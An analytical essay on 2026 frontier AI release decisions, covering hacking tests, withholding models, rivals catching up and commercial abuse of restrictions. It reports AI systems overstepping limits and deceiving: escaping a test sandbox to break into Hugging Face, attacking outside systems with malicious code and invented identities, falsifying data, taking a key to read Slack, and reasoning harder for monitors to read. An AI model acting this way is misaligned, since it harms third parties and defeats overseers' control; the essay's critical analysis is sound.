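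Zero Energy is a much harder test than the small, weakly defended network that Mythos Preview completed in April. The AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the new network had stronger security and that its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

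GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, broke in on all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before.

AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that there was no security team to notice the attack and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore show what the models can do, which is what matters for a capability threshold, but they don't show what a customer could get the models to do.

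AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. The results fit the part of the definition about attacking a hardened target from start to finish, but they are weaker evidence about finding flaws in many real systems, because Zero Energy is one simulated network.

AISI published these results on 1 December, three months after OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. It had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so OpenAI, unlike the public, could have learned the outcome before the launch.

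The outside tests of Astra's behaviour are less favourable to self-assessment. OpenAI tested whether Astra would do what its other models had done to Hugging Face. It gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises that could be bypassed by breaking into the system running them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

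AISI tested a similar temptation in a fully simulated setting, so Astra did no real damage. Astra had to solve a hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra targeted systems on the internet that were not part of the challenge. In some of these runs, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to persuade their maintainers to accept it. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, Astra targeted such systems in 2 of 500 runs.

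The difference between 0% and 12% is a strong argument for letting outsiders design some of the tests. OpenAI's staff had built their tests around the accident they had just had, and the same model behaved much worse in a variation they had not thought of. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's result in its system card, but it was free to release the model despite that result and did so the same day.

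Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which weakens all evidence of this kind. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way.

Another of OpenAI's results is harder to interpret than it looks. The company had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

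OpenAI identified such cases by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. It also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 may therefore be due to the monitor missing more cases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company takes this loss of visibility seriously. But the framework has no threshold for it, so staff had to decide for themselves whether the loss should delay the release.

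OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September, six days after the release began, adding a warning that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning was useful, but it would have been more useful before the release.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Constantin describes GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI skipped version 6.1.

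OpenAI's decision is evidence that internal tests can stop a product. OpenAI listened to its researchers' worries about the model's greater persistence, even though persistence is a selling point for a model that works on its own for hours. The company's hacking threshold did not force the decision, since a model rated Critical was already on sale.

It was still a fairly easy test of the company's restraint. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI gave up only the improvement from one version to the next, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready about seven weeks later. Holding back its only competitive model for a year would have been a much bigger sacrifice. The announcement also came the day before technology executives met President Trump to discuss safety, which was a good time to appear careful. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported the delay first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the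 timing.

Outsiders could not check the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet. They would have needed to know which tests OpenAI used, how the model scored and what score would have been enough, and Jain's remark included none of this information. Customers and independent researchers also could not run their own tests, because the model was not for sale.

Comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra does little to show whether OpenAI applied a consistent rule. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and OpenAI still released it. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved much worse, which would mean that a stable rule had worked. Or it may have behaved about as well, and OpenAI may have become stricter in the meantime, which would mean that the rule depended on the company's attitude at the time. This is why Barez, when he praised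 the decision, also asked for a way to learn how OpenAI had reached it.

A wrong decision to withhold a model is also harder to discover than a wrong decision to release one, because the evidence that a withheld model was safe enough stays inside the company. Customers, researchers and eventually victims will find out if a released model is too dangerous.

### What the company gains and what others lose

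Even a developer that measured danger perfectly could make the wrong decision, because other people bear most of the harm from a release and receive many of the benefits.

Suppose a company would earn $1 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $5 billion. If the company would bear 10% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected cost is $0.5 billion. That is less than it would earn, so it releases the model. If users gain $2 billion beyond what they pay, the expected net loss to everyone, including the company, is $2 billion.

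If the company would instead earn only $0.4 billion, perhaps because few customers can pay much, it withholds the model, because its share of the harm is still $0.5 billion. It does so even if users would have gained $8 billion, in which case the release would have left everyone taken together $3.4 billion better off.

| Illustrative figures, in billions of dollars | High earnings | Low earnings |
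|---|---|---|
| Company's earnings from release | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Users' gain beyond what they pay | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Expected harm to everyone | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Company's share of the harm (10%) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Company's net result from release | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Company's decision | Release | Withhold |
| Net result of release for everyone | −2.0 | +3.4 |

In general, a company that thinks only of its own finances releases a model when

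P > s × H

where P is its earnings, H is the expected harm and s is the share of the harm that it bears. If U is what users gain beyond what they pay, release is better for everyone taken together when

P + U > H

The company's calculation leaves out all of the users' gain and, when s is 10%, 90% of the harm. The company may therefore wrongly release or wrongly withhold a model, so outsiders cannot conclude that a decision to withhold was right just because the company made it.

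Better testing alone does not solve this. The company with $1 billion at stake would release the model unless it expected more than $10 billion of harm. If its testers raised their estimate from $5 billion to $9 billion and its managers fully believed them, the company would still release the model.

Making the company pay for all the harm would correct the first mistake but reinforce the second. The company with high earnings would rightly withhold its model. The company with low earnings would expect to lose $4.6 billion instead of $0.1 billion, so it would have even less reason to release a model that would do more good than harm. It would need either some payment for the wider benefits or a less risky way to release the model, such as vetted access.

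Real managers do not think only of money, and the people who held back GPT-6.1 Astra may have cared a great deal about strangers. They also cannot estimate expected harm to the nearest billion dollars. A total for everyone does not show who gains and who loses. The $8 billion that other people gain does not compensate a hospital that suffers an attack. This is one reason to want a public authority to have some say even when the total favours release.

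### Developers that change their own rules

A developer that judges its own model usually also writes the standard, and it can change that standard later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features that developers' policies share. Such updates can be legitimate, because companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone had built a model that came near them and were bound to get some wrong. A change is more worrying when it loosens a rule that one of the company's models is about to break.

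OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on 1 September as on 7 August, and it announced that its own model, Astra, had met it. But it had changed the framework in 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It announced a rewrite in August 2026, so the next model may face different rules again.

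Anthropic made a larger retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptably low whatever its rivals did. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the public may face much the same danger, with fewer careful people working at the frontier. But the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other companies did. After a company withdraws such a promise, outsiders have good reason to wonder which of its other promises it would keep under the same pressure.

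Release decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 suggest that thresholds matter less than they seem to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although none of its thresholds required this, while OpenAI began selling a model that had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking. In both cases, managers' judgment of the remaining risk mattered most.

OpenAI has since moved towards requiring staff to write down their reasons. On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. The paper says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.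 In November OpenAI adopted safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

A safety case requires staff to show why a model is safe enough, so a missing test is a reason to wait, whereas under a threshold a model can go ahead if no test catches it. AISI's 60 runs had no bearing on whether Astra was Critical, because that rating concerns ability. But staff arguing in a safety case that Astra stays within its instructions would have to address those runs, perhaps by showing that their monitoring would have stopped each attack before it reached a real project.

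How strict a safety case is depends on who reviews its argument. In the nuclear industry, a plant's operator typically writes the safety case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. OpenAI both writes and accepts its own safety cases. Colleagues who want a launch to succeed may overlook a weak step in the argument that an outsider would question.

The four outside groups that began work on OpenAI's premises in November could provide some of that outside scrutiny. OpenAI's protocols for the groups cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI invited the groups and still decides whether to release a model. But if they can examine the next model that OpenAI holds back and publish what they find, the public could at least learn what standard OpenAI applied and how far the model fell short of it.

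## What withholding achieves when rivals catch up

Even a developer that judges its own model correctly can withhold only that model. If another company builds and sells a similar one, the first company's restraint has only delayed its availability. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the delay was at most 23 days until a comparable model with safeguards was on general sale, and about seven months until anyone could download one.

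### The first rivals

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found the two models comparable. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

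GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference that means very little. Two models with the same one-in-four chance of finishing each run would get different totals about four times out of five. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on AISI's expert-level puzzles, with 71.4% against 68.6%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%, so OpenAI had nearly closed the gap with Mythos Preview in a single new version.

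Anthropic may have kept a small lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished this attack in 6 of 10 runs and the institute's other simulation in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5's score on this attack rose to 3 of 10.

By June even that lead was doubtful. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted defenders, scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws, so it is weaker evidence about finding new ones, the ability that worried Anthropic most. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, OpenAI said the Cyber version was no more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5 and only refused less. If so, the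 public was already using a model with much the same ability, behind safeguards.

A skilled attacker may not have needed either company's best model. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well when its user gave it more help.

### When anyone could download one

Defenders kept their head start after GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's monopoly, because attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The head start is more certain to end when a comparable model is released with open weights, since users can remove its safeguards. Its length therefore depends more on how far open models lag behind closed ones than on how far OpenAI lags behind Anthropic.

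Estimates of that lag depend on the ability measured. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag in hacking seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October comparison for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

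The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on the test. The post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

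AISI, which builds its own tests, estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which have stronger security than the old ones. Moonshot published its weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Alex Stamos was close when he guessed in April that open models were six months from matching the leaders at finding bugs.

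| Date in 2026 | Comparable model | Test result | Who could use it | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Finished 2 of 10 simulated attacks; Mythos Preview finished 3 | Any customer, with safeguards | 23 days |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% on CyberGym; Mythos 5 scored 83.8% | Vetted defenders | Under 3 months |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Similar to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks | Anyone | About 7 months |

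Anthropic's forecast was badly wrong about its nearest competitor but roughly right about open weights. The error mattered because a company plans its repairs differently when it expects to have at least six months rather than three weeks.

A steady lag also gives limited protection, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to find a flaw that nobody has fixed, not the newest one. AISI measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete reliably. In February it estimated that this time was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. Open models that stay six months behind such a trend still become much more dangerous each year.

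Nathan Lambert argued in April against alarm over open models but was less sure by autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October, which people called "Black October", and reports of strain among the specialists who respond to break-ins. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now trying to fix things. Disclosed flaws are ones that somebody has reported, so the wave is evidence that defenders as well as attackers were finding flaws faster.

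### The least cautious developer decides

Once several developers have similar models, the public gets one as soon as any of them decides to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines this kind of situation in general. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are greater and goes ahead, which cools the planet for everyone.

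This can happen even if no country is selfish or reckless. Each may want what is best for the world and make an honest estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. But the highest estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because, as Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, everyone else thought the item was worth less.

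The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a probability p of wrongly judging it acceptable. One developer withholds the model with probability 1 − p. If n developers decide independently, the probability that all of them withhold it is that number multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one releases it is therefore

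1 − (1 − p)^n

If six developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the probability that all six hold back is 0.8^6, or about 26%. The probability that at least one releases it is about 74%.

| Chance that each developer wrongly releases | 1 developer | 3 developers | 6 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% | 65% |
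| 20% | 20% | 49% | 74% | 89% |

While no other model matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic alone decided whether a model that capable would be released. Each company that caught up added another developer that could make that decision, a move of about one column to the right in the table.

The formula assumes that the developers' mistakes are unrelated. But developers read each other's published tests, hire each other's staff and send models to the same outside testers. If all six always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would fall to 20%, although if that verdict were wrong, they would release six dangerous models. If they shared a verdict half the time and decided separately otherwise, the chance would be about 47%.

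Sharing evidence can help much more than this, because it can also make the verdict more accurate. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each party's estimate is the true value of acting plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 20% chance of wrongly releasing means the true value lies 0.84 standard deviations below zero. Averaging six equally good, independent estimates shrinks the typical error by a factor of √6, about 2.4. Six developers that pooled their estimates and acted on the average would therefore release the model only about 2% of the time, instead of 74%. Real developers share some blind spots, so they would gain less. They may also be unable to share everything, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help people do the same.

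Imitation could also make a precedent valuable. Suppose the first developer to decide has a 20% chance of releasing the model, but if it publicly withholds, the other five become more careful and their chance of releasing drops to 5% each. The chance that somebody releases the model is then 38%, about half what it was. Imitation can also make releases more likely, because a clause like the one in OpenAI's framework about rivals' releases lets one careless release lead to others.

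Commercial pressure makes the problem worse than the formula implies. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a developer also wants to sell its model and may favor release when the risk is uncertain.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that people who can each act alone become more reluctant to do so. A developer about to release a model could ask why all its rivals have decided against it, and treat their caution as evidence that its own estimate of the release's value is too high. In one example with four parties, each should act only if its estimate is a full standard deviation above zero. The parties could also vote, or leave the decision to an institution they all accept. In 1974, biologists similarly paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until they agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. But a developer that holds back alone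 cannot make its rivals follow any of this advice.

The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects the advice and defends acting without general consent. Some famous cases support it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They reply that strong pressures to conform may have made past societies too cautious, so some extra boldness was useful. That is little reassurance about AI developers, whose investors and customers mostly push them to release.

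A better objection is that the formula applies only when a release does more harm than good. If a release is beneficial, it helps that many developers can make it, because no single overcautious company can then keep a useful tool from everyone. GPT-5.5 may be an example. AISI's tests found it about as capable as Mythos Preview, but that does not show OpenAI was wrong to sell it with safeguards. The problem also reverses when several bodies must all approve a release, as under a law that gave many agencies a veto, because the most pessimistic one can then block a useful release.

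### Leaks and accidents

Restraint can fail even if no rival catches up. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, and communicated through a private Discord channel.

Their method was simple. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's online address from information about Anthropic's past habits, which hackers had obtained from the startup Mercor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic told PYMNTS that it was investigating and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems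 (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*).

This failure was much less serious than a theft of the weights would have been, because the model stayed on servers where Anthropic could close the accounts. But a company can cut off only the users it knows about. The model was meant for a few dozen vetted organisations, yet it had unvetted users from the first day, and it seems to have been luck that they did no harm. Giving more defenders access also makes a leak more likely, because every contractor and partner with access is another way in.

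The second kind of failure comes from the developer's own use of a model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test inside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test.

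Another company suffered a break-in even though OpenAI had not let any customer use the more powerful model. The incident is clear evidence that withholding a model from customers does not address the risk from testing it, which may be greatest early on, when staff know least about what a new model will do. It does not clearly show that the unreleased model was uniquely dangerous, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, was also involved.

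### Keeping models inside for good

In November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing for a much longer form of withholding. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described debates about whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how common each view was, but the sources agreed that the companies were struggling to control what they had built.

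The companies already keep some models to themselves. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used the model heavily for programming and generating data, and that Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions the company routinely trains.

Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from renting it. The companies could still sell products made with its help, in science or mathematics for example, without giving customers the model itself. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins with training and covers its own use. The Hugging Face break-in supports the spokesperson's claim. The staff quoted by Mills were most worried about models that trick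 the people supervising them, and such a model endangers its developer first.

Permanent internal use would also make the problem of rivals worse in one respect. A company that uses its best model to write code and produce training data can build the next model faster, while defenders outside the company get nothing from it. Project Glasswing at least used Mythos Preview on other people's software. If developers came to treat internal-only use as the responsible choice, the public would face the risks of more capable models with fewer of the benefits, and would know less about what those models can do.

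### Delaying training

Anthropic announced a different kind of restraint on 30 November. It was postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

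Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a six-week delay to Anthropic's model to postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think their forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

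The same forecasters think Anthropic's less conspicuous measure could do more. The company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making models more capable. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a model of progress that nobody can yet test. The comparison between the measures is more reliable than the number of days.

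People easily confuse delaying training with withholding a release. The summary of Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the postponed training as a postponed release. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic also paused general releases, but that was a separate decision about models it had already trained or was about to finish.

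While a company delays training a model, nobody can steal it, it cannot escape from a test, and staff cannot use it to build its successor. Withholding a finished model prevents none of these, but the model can help chosen defenders find flaws in their software before attackers have anything similar. A developer should therefore withhold a model if it fears what customers would do with it, and delay training if it fears the model itself or doubts that it can keep the weights secure.

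A training delay is also harder for outsiders to check. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Only someone with access to the company's computing records could tell.

A developer acting alone cannot sustain either measure for much longer than its lead lasts. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

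### When a short head start is worth having

A few weeks are worth having if defenders can finish important repairs in that time, as Mozilla could and most volunteer maintainers could not.

The repairs also have to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, read Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped and turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Before such models were available, a software maker could more safely publish a fix some days before delivering it. Now the head start from withholding a model is much more useful if software makers deliver their fixes before rivals catch up.

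Withholding a model also disadvantages defenders who are not on the list, but they lose little in 23 days, especially if attackers have no comparable model either. On balance, the restriction on Mythos Preview was justified, because some of the most widely used software became safer and a similar model soon went on general sale. The case for continuing the restriction weakened on 30 April. A developer in the same position should plan for that by giving access first to those whose repairs protect the most people, and by reviewing the restriction as soon as a rival catches up instead of relying on its own forecast.

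Withholding the most dangerous functions, such as writing exploits, may still make sense while every comparable model has working safeguards. Once one of those models lacks them, attackers will use it, and the first developer's restraint will mostly inconvenience its own customers.

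## How competitors could abuse the precedent

Withholding a model can bring its developer publicity, please its partners and slow its rivals, even if the model is not very dangerous. A company could therefore copy Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview for these benefits and skip the testing and repairs that justified it. Careful companies get the same benefits, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company's safety concerns are sincere.

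### Danger as advertising

A company with an unremarkable model could announce that it was too dangerous to sell, describe a few alarming tests and let nobody else check them. Journalists would write about the model's power, and large customers would ask for access. As long as the model stayed private, nobody could show that it was ordinary. Critics suspected OpenAI of doing something like this with GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive made a similar charge against Anthropic.

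In April 2026, Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Altman had compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, is about to drop it on people and then tells them, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", but only if the seller picks them as customers. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

The joke was wrong about who was paying, because Anthropic had promised its partners free use worth $100 million. But Anthropic did charge a high price after that. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the price was two and a half times that of the more capable Fable 5, which went on general sale in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

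Six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to a company's own advantage. He said Anthropic was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. But California's SB 53, the best-known of these laws, puts its main duties on large developers, including Anthropic, so it would do little to hold back most startups.

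Altman's charge of publicity-seeking is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic clearly gained attention from Mythos Preview, but the announcement could be good advertising and still be true. A company that only wanted publicity would have avoided outside tests. AISI and Mozilla both used the model and found it much better than earlier ones, though Stenberg, the developer of curl, did not.

On 7 May, within weeks of Altman's remark, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, Axios reported. The Decoder described how the models at OpenAI's three levels of access responded to a request for an exploit for a known flaw. The public model refused, the version for vetted defenders wrote and documented the code, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a demonstration, also ran the attack and took over a test server. OpenAI's launch partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike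 and Palo Alto Networks, all of which had been on Anthropic's list a month earlier.

OpenAI was somewhat hypocritical, because Altman had mocked a company for protecting only the customers it picked, and OpenAI then picked who could use its least restricted model. But OpenAI was already selling the underlying model, with safeguards, to everyone, so it held back much less than Anthropic had. It is also hard to prove that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, because OpenAI had a vetted-access programme before Altman spoke.

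A shared problem better explains the restrictions, since neither company could easily tell whether someone requesting an exploit was a defender or an attacker. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to show that Anthropic's caution was unnecessary, yet it still reserved the riskiest functions for vetted users. This is fairly good evidence that the problem is real.

### Exclusivity sold as safety

Vetted access also gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne both sell software that protects companies' computers, but only CrowdStrike was among Anthropic's eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview. SentinelOne became a launch partner for OpenAI's programme in May. For about a month, CrowdStrike could tell customers that it was working with the most powerful hacking model in the world.

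A month of restricted access probably made little difference to either company. But if a restriction lasted a year, a developer could use access to reward its investors or to win large contracts from companies afraid of being left out, while describing its choices as careful vetting.

A developer could have innocent reasons for choosing large companies as partners. Their repairs protect the most people, their staff can use the model well, and a developer can monitor a few dozen partners more closely than a few thousand. A greedy developer and a careful one might therefore choose nearly the same partners. The difference would show in how they treated applicants who were important to public safety but had no commercial value to the developer, or who were loyal customers of a rival.

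Competition law would probably not have stopped Anthropic from restricting access to Mythos Preview. American companies are generally free to choose their customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding competitors, so a court would first ask whether the developer had monopoly power. That would be hard to show here, since a comparable model went on general sale within 23 days. The court would also ask whether the restriction harmed competition as a whole and whether the developer had a legitimate reason for it.

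In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped offering a joint ticket with its smaller rival, giving up sales without a convincing business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court said that *Aspen Skiing* was close to the outer limit of liability. A developer would be at greater risk of liability if it sold its own security products and kept the model from rival sellers while calling the refusal a safety measure. In the European Union, a dominant company may not put some customers at a competitive disadvantage by treating equivalent customers differently, unless it can show an objective justification.

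The law is much stricter when competitors decide together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept the dangers of competition as a defence. Developers that agreed to hold back their models could face the same objection, even though such agreements would be one of the best protections against the least cautious company. They could probably share safety evidence through a body such as AISI with less legal risk, but a firm agreement on release dates might need permission from Congress.

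### Restrictions that protect the developer

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model and notified users. Fable 5 still answered requests about building advanced AI, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse without telling users. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. The methods for weakening answers included altering the user's request, steering the model's internal activity and using a small amount of extra training.

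Anthropic said it introduced the new limits because recent models could speed up their own development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's examples of affected work: pretraining systems, infrastructure for training on many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company said the limits avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

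Anthropic takes this danger seriously in its safety framework, which has a threshold for AI that automates large-scale research. But the limits also benefited Anthropic commercially, because rivals lost the help of its best model while its own researchers kept it. The company had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release, so investors would soon be judging how long its lead might last.

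Jeremy Howard, who had reported on the hostility to OpenAI over GPT-2, argued that the policy let the leading company keep advancing while sabotaging others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Goldman noted that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the protest.

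Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. This figure understates the harm to people who work on AI. Because the limits were hidden, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the question had been unclear or Anthropic had interfered. The researcher could spend days looking for an error in an experiment without knowing that Anthropic had made the model help with it badly.

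An innocent explanation for the secrecy is that rule-breakers could learn from a visible refusal which requests to reword. But hackers can reword requests too, and Anthropic notified them. It is hard to see why someone training a rival language model called for more secrecy than a criminal trying to break into a hospital. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid disrupting legitimate users, since it warned after the change that they might see more false alarms.

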